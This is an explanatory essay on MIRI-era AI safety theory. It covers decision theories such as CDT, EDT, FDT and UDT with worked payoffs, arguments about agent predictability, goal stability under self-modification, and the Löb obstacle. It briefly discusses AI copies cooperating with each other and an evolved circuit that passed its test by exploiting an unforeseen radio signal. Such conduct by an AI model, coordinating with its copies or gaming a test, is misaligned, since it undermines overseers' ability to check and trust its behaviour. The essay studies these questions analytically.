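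Dewey's reasoning addressed the fear of small design mistakes. If many slightly wrong designs lead back to safe behaviour, nobody has to find the exact one beforehand. But he called his arguments loose and noted that very little research had tested the approach. He thought learned rules of reasoning might not carry over to a machine much more powerful than a human, and that parts of MIRI's programme, such as the theory of uncertainty about mathematics, might turn out to be necessary. He expected failures in earlier systems to warn of some problems but not all, since an AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise.

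Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called Dewey's summary of the case decent but changed the emphasis. He expected even a safe AI to have some bugs, and worried more about early choices that look minor and become very hard to undo. For example, the designers of the C programming language decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still causing security holes decades later. He also thought the usefulness of Bayesian ideas in machine learning showed that basic theory helps in AI. Asked which failures a given piece of theory would prevent, he said there was usually no simple match, and that better understanding should help with many failures at once. That is plausible of basic science in general, but it gave a funder little to check.

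Dewey thought a 10% chance of significant help was enough reason to continue some of this work. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a difference, and MIRI was ready to use more. He also gave weight to the disagreement of thoughtful people who had studied the risk for years. But the research attracted few machine learning researchers to AI safety, and he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from attracting them. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

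Open Philanthropy increased its support sooner than this suggested. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher outside MIRI had written a very positive review of one of its results. The result was about uncertainty over mathematical facts, not decision theory.

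## Is standard decision theory defective in ways that matter?

In the medical example, "the probability of an outcome if the agent takes this action" needed no explanation. Philosophers define this probability precisely in two ways, and each definition leads to a different decision theory. The two theories agree when an action is correlated only with its own effects. They can disagree when someone has predicted the action, and the researchers who prioritized decision theory thought that both theories then recommend the wrong action in some cases an AI might face.

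### Two readings of one probability

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome given the action, meaning how likely the outcome looks to someone who learns that the agent took it:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of the outcome if something imposes the action on the agent:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation. In a causal Bayesian network, where arrows run from causes to effects, do(a) means cutting every arrow that leads into the action, setting the action to *a*, and recalculating only the variables downstream of it.

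For example, doctors order urgent scans for patients who look very ill, so scanned patients die more often than others and P(death | scan) is high. P(death | do(scan)) is much lower, because scanning everybody would not make them ill. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) interprets EDT's expected utility as the average utility of the people in a population who actually take an action, and CDT's as the average if everybody were made to take it.

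Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, sets the two formulas against each other. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and has otherwise left it empty. With dollars as the measure of utility, EDT gives:

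one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent that follows EDT takes only the opaque box. An agent that follows CDT takes both, reasoning that its choice can't change what the predictor put in the opaque box. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, that box is worth $1,000,000*p* and both are worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning, so CDT agents usually leave with $1,000 and EDT agents with $1,000,000.

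EDT favours taking one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If her accuracy is *R*, EDT values taking one box at $1,000,000*R* and taking both at $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*R*, so it favours one box whenever *R* is above 0.5005.

CDT's supporters point to a problem where their answer looks right. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, EDT assigns a value of $990,000 to refraining and $11,000 to smoking, the same figures as for the boxes. But refraining doesn't protect anyone from cancer, and most philosophers think the agent should smoke, as CDT recommends.

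EDT's defenders reply that the agent would notice her own craving and infer from it that she probably has the lesion, so lighting a cigarette would give her no further evidence of it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, answers with a lesion that changes which decision rule people use but not their desires, so there is no craving to notice. Neal adds that an EDT agent would pay to find out whether she had this lesion, and would then smoke whatever the result.

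Yudkowsky and Soares accept the defence based on craving and rely on a different case against EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether this is true. He writes to her only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be a sign that the house is sound, so EDT tells her to pay. Her payment does nothing about termites. If 1% of houses have them, an owner who would pay loses $10,990 on average:

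0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

An owner who would refuse loses $10,000. The predictor can therefore make money from anyone he knows follows EDT, however well she understands her own desires.

### Why programs are easy to predict

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that nobody meets such predictors. Predicting people very accurately may indeed be infeasible. Neal thinks it would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts, which could depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. No existing technology comes close to making the necessary measurements, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy.

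None of this protects a program on an ordinary digital computer from being predicted. Anyone with its code, memory and inputs can run a copy on a faster machine and see its choice in advance. The copy may choose differently if the original also receives something unpredictable, such as live video from outside. Neal mentions the digital case but sets it aside, because Newcomb's problem is about how people should decide, and he is not sure that the right answer for an AI would be the same. The digital case matters most for AI safety. A developer who tests a copy of a program before releasing it is already a predictor of this kind, and so is a rival who has stolen the code.

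A program may also have to deal with a copy of itself. Suppose two copies, in separate rooms, must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other copy does, defecting gains a copy $1,000, so two CDT copies both defect, and each gets $999,000 less than if both had cooperated. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a question of this type in its tests of language models.

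CDT agents can also lose money to a stranger, as in an example Neal discusses that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in 2021. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in every box that he predicts the buyer will not take. He cannot have predicted that the buyer would take both, so at most one box is empty. The buyer must therefore think that at least one box has an even chance or better of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 in expectation, so a CDT agent buys it. A seller with a copy of the agent's program knows which box it will pick and leaves that one empty. He can repeat the sale with every copy of the program he meets.

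A buyer who picked between the boxes at random would make a profit, so the puzzle's rules exclude random choice. Neal objects that this may amount to excluding CDT itself. He argues that in a related problem, a person using CDT would keep changing her mind until her final choice was effectively random, and he wonders whether the same is true here. This defence works better for people than for programs, because a program normally calculates its random numbers from a starting value, and a seller who copies the program copies that value too.

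The program could buy a physical source of randomness, but it might choose not to. In a puzzle that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from an old story, Death will be waiting in whichever of two cities the agent chooses, and can predict even any random numbers the agent calculates. The agent can pay $1 for a truly random coin, which would give it an even chance of a life worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares show that a CDT agent turns the coin down. It knows that Death will be wherever it goes, but it treats Death's location as independent of its choice when comparing the cities, so it acts as if it already had at least an even chance of surviving. This is a defect by the agent's own standards, because it wants to live and believes that its plan will kill it.

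### A node for the agent's computation

Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, repairs CDT by changing the network. An ordinary causal network for Newcomb's problem has two paths:

disposition → action → payout

disposition → prediction → opaque box → payout

The agent's disposition, meaning the facts about it that the predictor studied, causes both the action and the prediction. When a CDT agent considers taking one box, it treats that action as if its disposition did not cause it. It therefore leaves the probability of the prediction unchanged, as though the predictor might fail on this one occasion.

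In TDT's network the shared parent is the output of the agent's decision computation, and the agent imagines setting that node and not the action. Functional decision theory (FDT), the version that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, keeps this idea. Its formula can be written as

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(F = a)) × U(o)

where *F* is the output of the agent's decision function on the problem it faces. Setting *F* to "one box" changes the action and also makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, which is worth $990,000. Setting it to "both boxes" is worth $11,000. With the lesion, no arrow runs from *F* to the cancer, so the chance of cancer is the same for both choices and the agent smokes. It also cooperates with its copy, since *F* is the parent of both actions. One formula therefore gives the answer that makes the agent richest in each of the three cases, which neither EDT nor CDT does.

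The extra node has a justification that doesn't depend on these payoffs. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world might both work out 6288 + 1048. Someone who knew how each was built and which keys people pressed, but hadn't done the sum, would expect to see 7336 on one display after seeing it on the other. In a Bayesian network, two variables should stop being informative about each other once their common causes are known, but the two displays remain informative. A node for the answer to the sum, with an arrow to each display, accounts for the remaining correlation.

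SIAI's favoured theory was thus an extension of Bayesian networks, a mainstream AI tool. It needed only their basic techniques, which is consistent with Nesov's remark that graphical models were mostly useless "beyond the basics". But Pearl developed those techniques within mainstream AI, which Nesov's reading list largely left out.

Some LessWrong readers concluded that CDT had never been at fault, because a CDT agent with an accurate causal graph would take one box and nobody building such an agent would give it the bad graph that philosophers assume. They are only half right. An agent that has the accurate graph but still imagines setting its action cuts the arrow from *F* to the action, leaves the prediction alone and takes both boxes. It takes one box only if it imagines setting *F*, which also affects the prediction. One could call that CDT too, but then the dispute is about a name,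 and the agent's designer still has to choose which node the agent sets.

Neal has a better argument for CDT. Suppose the predictor works by running a simulation so detailed that the simulated person has the same thoughts as the real one. Someone facing the boxes cannot then tell which of the two she is. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With an even chance of each, the causal benefit of taking one box is

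½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT then recommends taking one box without a new node, and Neal concludes that FDT is superfluous where it seems most applicable. The argument assumes that a simulation of a person is conscious, and that the simulated person wants the real one to get the money. A program's designers can easily meet the second condition by giving it a utility function that refers to its owner's bank balance, so that the payment has the same value whether the program is the original or the copy.

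But a predictor may not need to run a simulation. She could read the program's source code and prove that it will take both boxes, as a mathematician can prove that a formula always gives an even number without trying every case. The program then has no reason to consider that it might be a simulation, so CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal allows that there may be intermediate cases, where a prediction is too accurate to count as mere statistics but involves no conscious being. He finds it hard to say whether such cases exist for people, but the proof from source code looks like one for programs.

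### Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

In some problems the agent already knows what the predictor did. Yudkowsky and Soares take one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent does not pay, because it has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent does not pay either, because it already knows that it is safe. An agent that foresees this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it to die. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, an agent that would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one that would not pay loses $990,000.

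In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Nesov posted on LessWrong, a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid her $100 on tails. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never meet her again.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
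| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The table assumes a perfect predictor, but paying remains the better policy as long as she is right more than 50.5% of the time. An agent following CDT or EDT nevertheless refuses. It has seen the coin, so it gives heads a probability of zero and compares only losing $100 with losing nothing. An agent following the original form of TDT also refuses, because it too updates on the evidence before comparing actions.

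Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, leaves out that update. The agent does not ask which action is best given what it has seen. It asks which policy, covering every possible observation, has the highest expected utility by the probabilities it held beforehand:

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o | do(F = π)) × U(o)

Here π is a policy and P is the prior. The agent then does what the best policy prescribes for the observation it has made. It pays in counterfactual mugging, and it pays the driver in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies.

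They support this step by appeal to precommitment. A CDT agent told about the game before the toss would sign a binding contract to pay on tails, since signing would cause the predictor to expect payment. They think an agent should do what it would have signed up for, even without a contract. The argument is strong for a designer, who chooses a program's policy before it meets any predictors. It is much weaker for someone who first hears of the game after the coin has landed, has made no plan and knows that the $10,000 is out of reach. UDT also depends heavily on the prior, because the agent keeps acting on probabilities that it now knows are out of date.

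### Doing better and choosing rationally

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks the theory is wrong. He imagines a man who would be ruined if his secret came out, and who can keep it quiet with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Schwarz writes that of course the man should pay. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse seldom attract blackmailers. But this man has already attracted one, so he can no longer avoid blackmail.

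The example is less damaging than it looks, because FDT recommends refusing only against an extremely accurate predictor. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay. Someone who would pay loses at most $1. If the blackmailer misjudges 1% of those who would refuse, a refuser loses $10,000 on average, so FDT recommends paying. It recommends refusing only if he misjudges fewer than about one in a million of them. In that case the two sides do disagree, and Schwarz admits that neither can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

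Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Of two people who have both received the blackmailer's threat, the one who pays does far better. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes the problems they avoid by being known to follow FDT. Schwarz thinks an engineer could reasonably count those. But the result then depends on the environment, since someone might deliberately punish agents who use FDT.

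Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this last point. They agree that a predictor could reward any rule, even "take the option that comes first in the alphabet", and they call such problems unfair. In a fair problem the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, since any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million.

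Schwarz gives an example with no hostile predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values even a miserable existence and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, which makes his life much worse than if he had followed CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares could call the comparison unfair, because a son who followed CDT would owe his existence to a father who used a different theory. But that reply limits FDT's advantage to cases where the agent's own behaviour determines the outcome, and real agents constantly benefit from other people's decisions.

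His other suggestion is to leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent wants. If each of the two copies in the earlier example cares about the other's money as much as its own, cooperating is better whatever the other does. The total is $2,000,000 rather than $1,001,000 if the other cooperates, and $1,001,000 rather than $2,000 if the other defects. Schwarz thinks that evolution may have done something like this to people, by giving them sympathy and a taste for revenge. His agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he considers too rare to worry about. He does not discuss the problem this suggestion raises for Friendly AI, where the aim was to give a machine exactly the right goals and keep them intact. His remedy changes the goals to make up for a fault in the decision procedure.

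In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (2018), Greaves, who directed Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, said that nobody had written up timeless, updateless or functional decision theory as precisely as CDT and EDT. She was unsure whether they were rival theories or just intriguing ideas that might lead to one. The FDT paper had come out the year before, and its formula is as exact as CDT's once someone supplies the network. But her complaint does apply to the network, because the paper gives no general method for drawing it.

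The two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Academic decision theorists mostly want to know what makes a choice rational, and AI researchers want to know which procedure to build. Someone can believe that taking both boxes is rational and still build a machine that takes one, since building it before the prediction causes the box to be full. Paul Christiano, whose approach to alignment Dewey preferred, says in *Christiano decision theory excerpt* that causal decision theorists would not recommend an AI that uses CDT, because building one would have bad consequences. He thinks nearly everyone favours something updateless when the question is what to build. If he is right, Schwarz's intuitions about blackmail matter less to a designer than whether anyone can make an updateless procedure work.

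Sjölander complains that writers on both sides declare one theory right, or better than another, without saying how they measure success. His measure is the average utility that would result if someone imposed a theory on a whole population, for instance through education. He proposes "personal decision theory", under which each agent takes the action that it estimates would give it the most utility, and proves it optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. An AI developer is in a similar position to whoever imposes the theory, since every copy of a system gets the same procedure. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, had FDT compete against other theories in a simulation of evolution. Such contests make the theories concrete, but Schwarz's point still holds, because whoever writes the simulation chooses the problems the agents face.

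### Supposing that a fixed computation came out differently

An FDT agent has to consider what would happen if its decision function gave each possible output. But a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336, so all but one of these suppositions are impossible. Questions about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different are called logical counterfactuals, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of them.

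Ordinary logic can't tell us what would happen if the agent's program chose differently, because a false statement implies every statement. If someone has proved that the program takes both boxes, they can also prove that if it takes one box it gets $1,000,000, and that if it takes one box it gets nothing. Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason like this whenever they assume the opposite of a theorem to reach a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, its comparisons between options would be meaningless.

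Probabilities are also a problem. If the axioms of arithmetic imply that an agent's function outputs "both boxes", an agent certain of those axioms cannot consistently give probability 1 to the output "one box". Yudkowsky and Soares use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which shows that agents whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions act as if they maximise expected utility. Schwarz argues that the theorem does not apply here, because it requires probabilities to stay consistent under a supposition.

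Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be contradictory. An agent that is still deliberating similarly does not know its own output. The comparison is less convincing for an agent that has worked out what it will do, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an FDT agent to be almost certain that it will take one box.

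Even if impossible suppositions make sense, the agent has to know what else would change under each one. A rival's program might use the same rule but round every amount to the nearest $100. If the agent's function had given another answer, the rival's answer might or might not have changed too. For physical causes, experiments can show where the arrows in a causal graph go, and Pearl worked out how to infer them. No one has done this for arrows that start from a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and their formula takes the finished graph as an input. A designer who knows that two programs are exact copies can draw the arrows by hand, but an AI that meets programs its designers never saw would have to draw them itself.

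Neal shows that the gap affects even Newcomb's problem. He considers a predictor who sorts people into categories and predicts each person's choice from how others in the same category have chosen. In his example, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps in how they approach puzzles. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but the participants don't know what information she uses, which might be church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. Under EDT, the expected payoff is $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. Neal thinks people should take both, because that would be better whatever the link between their choices and her prediction turned out to be.

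Neal finds it unclear what FDT recommends here. The predictor has no model of anyone's decision function, which suggests taking both boxes. FDT agents would then usually leave with $1,000, and FDT's defenders would lose the argument from success that they use against CDT. But the predictions are based on the choices of earlier participants, who had decision functions of their own. An FDT agent might suppose that those choices would change along with its own, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical", and so take only one box. FDT's formula does not settle which answer is correct.

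## Does a well-specified decision procedure make an agent predictable?

Suppose researchers filled these gaps and agreed on one decision theory. Their agreement would make AI safer only if it helped designers know how a machine would behave. Supporters of the work expected that it would, for reasons that come down to three premises:

1. Designers who know an agent's decision procedure and its goals can work out what it will do.
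2. An agent that can rewrite itself keeps that procedure and those goals only if it is reflectively stable, which means that it would leave them alone if it had the chance to change them.
3. Designers who find a system by search or training know neither its procedure nor its goals, and have no grounds for expecting it to be stable.

In the strong version of this argument, the AI runs the procedure its designers specified. Yudkowsky meant this version when he wrote in 2009 that anyone with the complete decision process could run it as an AI. In the weak version, the AI may run something else, and the theory helps its designers understand what they have built. Engineers use mechanics in this way to design bridges, though a bridge does not perform the calculations.

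### What the theory would have to do

By 2018 MIRI was defending the weak version. MIRI staff member Rob Bensinger wrote that year that the institute's aim in studying decision theory was not to ensure that AGI systems would be "decision-theoretic, whatever that would involve". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes the reason he gave instead, which was that puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination showed that researchers still had large holes in their understanding of good reasoning. This account fits MIRI in 2018 better than it fits the institute in 2009, when it was called SIAI.

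Rice and Manheim describe four types of argument for highly reliable agent design, the wider programme that includes decision theory. The people they cite include Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, and John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher.

| Argument | What the research has to achieve | Someone who has made it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Something of use to AI safety | Wei Dai |
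| Deconfusion | Less confusion about minds and agency, with or without a precise theory | Soares, Bensinger |
| Precise specification | A theory precise enough to build at least one advanced AI that its designers understand | Demski, who expects this to be possible |
| Prediction | A theory precise enough to predict roughly what any advanced AI will do | Wentworth |

Precise specification is the strong version of the argument, and the other three are forms of the weak version. Prediction is by far the most demanding of those three, because it has to cover systems that other people built by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, although critics such as Dewey sometimes seemed to be arguing against it.

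They also note that every argument except incidental utility comes with a claim that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without this research. Supporters compare the attempt to flying to the Moon without calculus. Showing that the theory would help is far easier than showing that nothing else could replace it, and most of the supporters' evidence concerns only whether it would help.

Soares (2015) gave a full defence of the weak version in *MIRI's Approach*. He argued that testing alone could not make a superintelligent machine safe, and used an experiment from 2002 to explain why. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had an evolutionary algorithm design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions did without the capacitors that a human designer would use. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer.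 The circuit passed its test but would have failed in a room without a computer. Tests on a simulated board would not have exposed the problem unless the programmers had thought to simulate radio waves.

Soares wanted tools for examining a search process before anyone relied on its results, and he took probability theory as his model for them. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but someone who knows the theory can check whether a system's prior assigns zero probability to some possibility. If the medical program from earlier started with a zero probability of the disease, Bayes's rule would keep it at zero however many tests came back positive. A designer can find this fault in any program that handles uncertainty in a Bayesian way, without running the program.

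To find the missing tools, Soares asked what researchers could not do even if the task were much easier. Suppose they had a computer the size of Jupiter and wanted it only to make as much diamond as possible. They would know how to make it answer questions about pictures if an indestructible box displayed the pictures and scored the answers. The computer could try every program up to some length as a theory of the box, discard those that conflict with the data so far, and give the answers that the remaining theories predict will score well. Researchers would not need to examine how the theories work, because the method uses only the scores they predict.

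No box keeps a score for diamond, so the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares said that nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power. This difficulty bears on the first premise because the formula for expected utility takes U(o) as given. Designers who have written "more diamond is better" do not know the agent's goals in the sense the premise requires without also knowing what will count as diamond in the agent's model.

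Readers of Soares's essay made two good objections. One reader compared machine learning to computer graphics, where working systems combine many approximations that nobody analyses formally and people judge new methods by experiment. This reader would have tested a hundred childlike AIs for safety, then kept and improved the safest designs. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems could have defended their improvised rules in the same way, until Pearl and others showed that graphical models could perform many of the same tasks on a sound basis. The reader answered that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them in most of the others. This answer is a fair account of how machines became more capable, but it leaves open whether people could have understood those machines without the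 theory.

Another reader thought the diamond puzzle came from imagining a computer with unlimited power and a single true model of the world. They argued that a limited machine would switch between several models at different levels of detail, so anyone who built an AGI would have to link those models anyway. If so, the puzzle fails one of Soares's tests, since he wanted problems that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve.

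### Every agent maximises something

In 2008, Yudkowsky described a mind as a process that steers the future towards whatever its utility function ranks highest. In the comments on his essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the user Roko denied that every mind works this way. Roko imagined a universe with only two states, A and B, and a program that alternates between them for ever. Shane Legg replied that the program perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 if the states alternate and 0 otherwise. Roko answered that he had meant functions that assign values to states of the universe. He added that if they may assign values to whole histories, every agent trivially maximises utility.

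His reply is easy to prove. Let h* be whatever history an agent in fact produces, and define

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and 0 otherwise

The agent's behaviour then has the highest possible utility. Over ten steps, Roko's universe has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and each is the best according to some function of this kind. Someone who learns only that an agent maximises expected utility therefore cannot rule out any of them.

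The claim becomes informative once we restrict the agent's utility function, and all of its predictive power comes from that restriction. Suppose the agent gives A and B fixed, different values and adds up those values as the states occur. It must then choose A every time or B every time, which rules out 1,022 of the histories.

That assumption may be false. Another participant pointed out that people value things that take time, such as experiencing pleasure, which no snapshot of the universe contains. A designer therefore can't insist that a sensible agent care only about states. A doctor who treated every second patient who tested positive, whatever the consequences, would seem irrational to her hospital. But she would be maximising the expected value of a function that rewards alternation, and the hospital could not predict her choices until it knew that she valued alternation.

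One argument seems to predict an AI's behaviour without any knowledge of its goals. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, traces it to Yudkowsky and to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Roughly, the argument is that a capable AI would not let others exploit it, so it should behave as if it maximised expected utility. The usual illustration is an agent that prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. If the agent will pay a cent each time it swaps a fruit for one it prefers, a dealer can offer it three swaps that leave it with the fruit it started with and three cents less.

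The agent's preferences are not circular if it cares about how it came to have its fruit. It may value an apple it got through two trades differently from one it has held all along, and it may think the trades were worth three cents. An observer can call it exploited only by assuming that it cares only about its fruit and its money. Even then, the argument restricts the form of the agent's preferences but not their content, so a machine that avoids every such trap could want to cure disease or to cover the planet with apples.

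The emptiness of the general claim undermines the weak version of the predictability argument much more than the strong one. Designers who write the utility function know what it rewards, even though they can't predict each action. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess program that played far better than its makers. They could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

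The first premise is plausible if it refers only to this more abstract kind of prediction. But Deep Blue could affect only a chessboard, whereas the designers of an AI that acts in the world would also need to know which side effects its plans might have. They can infer this from "it will try to achieve its goal" only if the goal already covers every side effect that matters.

### The approximation that actually runs

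Exact calculation is infeasible in most realistic problems, so any machine that follows a decision theory will only approximate it. Suppose the medical program has the right rule and the right costs, and estimates probabilities to within five percentage points. The patient with a positive test has a 9.2% chance of disease, but the program might report 4.5%, which is within that margin. Untreated disease has a cost of 100 and treatment has a cost of 5, so the program would withhold treatment when the exact probability justifies it. Knowing the rule for choosing between actions doesn't let us predict which patients will suffer from such errors.

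Errors also affect a maximiser systematically. If it compares a thousand equally good plans and each estimate contains a random error, it will choose the plan it overestimates most. The more plans it considers, the larger that overestimate is likely to be.

Software engineers can close part of the gap between specification and program with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, describes its use in flight controls, pacemakers and railway signalling. It became common for computer chips after a faulty division circuit cost Intel $500 million. Muehlhauser reported a common view that logic-based systems are better suited to formal verification than neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that mean little to an inspector. He thought this might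 be a reason to invest more in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones transparent.

Muehlhauser qualified the comparison by quoting a warning from John Fox, a specialist in safe AI for medicine, that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use. Even in IBM's CICS software, a well-known success for formal methods, developers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system. Muehlhauser also doubted that transparent systems would stay transparent as they grew. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to read than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he did not know how a system with 100,000 rules would compare with a network of 100,000 nodes. If the Bayesian network's nodes match no human concept, it may be no clearer than a neural network, so a hand-written specification can become as hard to understand as a trained system.

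In a 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said that proofs would concern the AI's reasoning rather than the whole world, because the environment is uncertain and logic describes it badly. Ideally, designers would prove that the AI updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, but he conceded that this was computationally intractable. He hoped instead for a proof that each change to the AI would be expected to improve its reasoning, without adding an independent chance of error each time.

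The last condition matters because small risks accumulate. If every self-modification has an independent probability *p* of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals survive *n* modifications with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each modification carries a one-in-a-million risk of altering the AI's goals, those goals have a 37% chance of surviving a million modifications and practically no chance of surviving a billion. For a 90% chance of surviving a billion, the risk per modification would have to be about one in ten billion. No realistic testing programme could establish a figure that low, which is why Yudkowsky wanted something like a proof at the point where the AI changes itself.

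### The Löb obstacle

By the time of that conversation, Yudkowsky expected only 10% of the work on Friendly AI to go into the rule by which the AI learns its goals. He expected the other 90% to go into the rest of the AI, so that the rule would keep working as the AI improved itself. The second premise was therefore central to his plans. In 2013, he and Marcello Herreshoff showed why the obvious way of satisfying it fails.

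Suppose an agent reasons in some formal theory T, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a successor that thinks faster but follows the same rule.

1. Before building the successor, the agent has to prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because it would have to do all the successor's thinking beforehand, and there would be little point in building it.
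3. It does know that the successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs to prove in T that whatever T proves about safety is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T already proves P.

If T could prove the principle in step 4 for every possible action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. The agent can trust its own theory only about actions it has already checked, so it can't approve a successor that uses the theory to decide whether new actions are safe.

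The theorem has a short proof, in which □P means "T proves P". Three facts hold for any ordinary theory of arithmetic T. If T proves P, then T proves □P. T also proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q, and that □P implies □□P. A method of Gödel's gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P. Suppose T proves □P → P.

- Since S implies □S → P, T proves that □S implies □□S → □P. But □S also implies □□S, so T proves □S → □P.
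- Combining this with the supposition, T proves □S → P.
- That statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S, and therefore also □S.
- From □S and □S → P, T proves P.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the same reasoning beyond arithmetic, to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. All of these logics become inconsistent once they allow sentences like S. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency and still give a defensible account of human-like belief.

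An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that each agent in a chain can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory proves strictly less than its own. A designer could give the first agent a theory T plus an assumption that T is sound, and give its successor only T. But the agent after that would need a theory weaker than T. To allow for a billion generations, the designer would have to give the first agent a billion such assumptions and have each generation drop one, so each successor, though meant as an improvement, could prove less than the agent before it.

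Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which each agent in an endless sequence can justify the next without falling below a set level of deductive power. They regarded these as a partial answer. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a more restrictive arrangement, where the second agent may think but not act, and the first agent takes any resulting action. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean making some parts of its code permanently unchangeable. The arrangement resembles Karnofsky's tool, with an older program in place of the human user.

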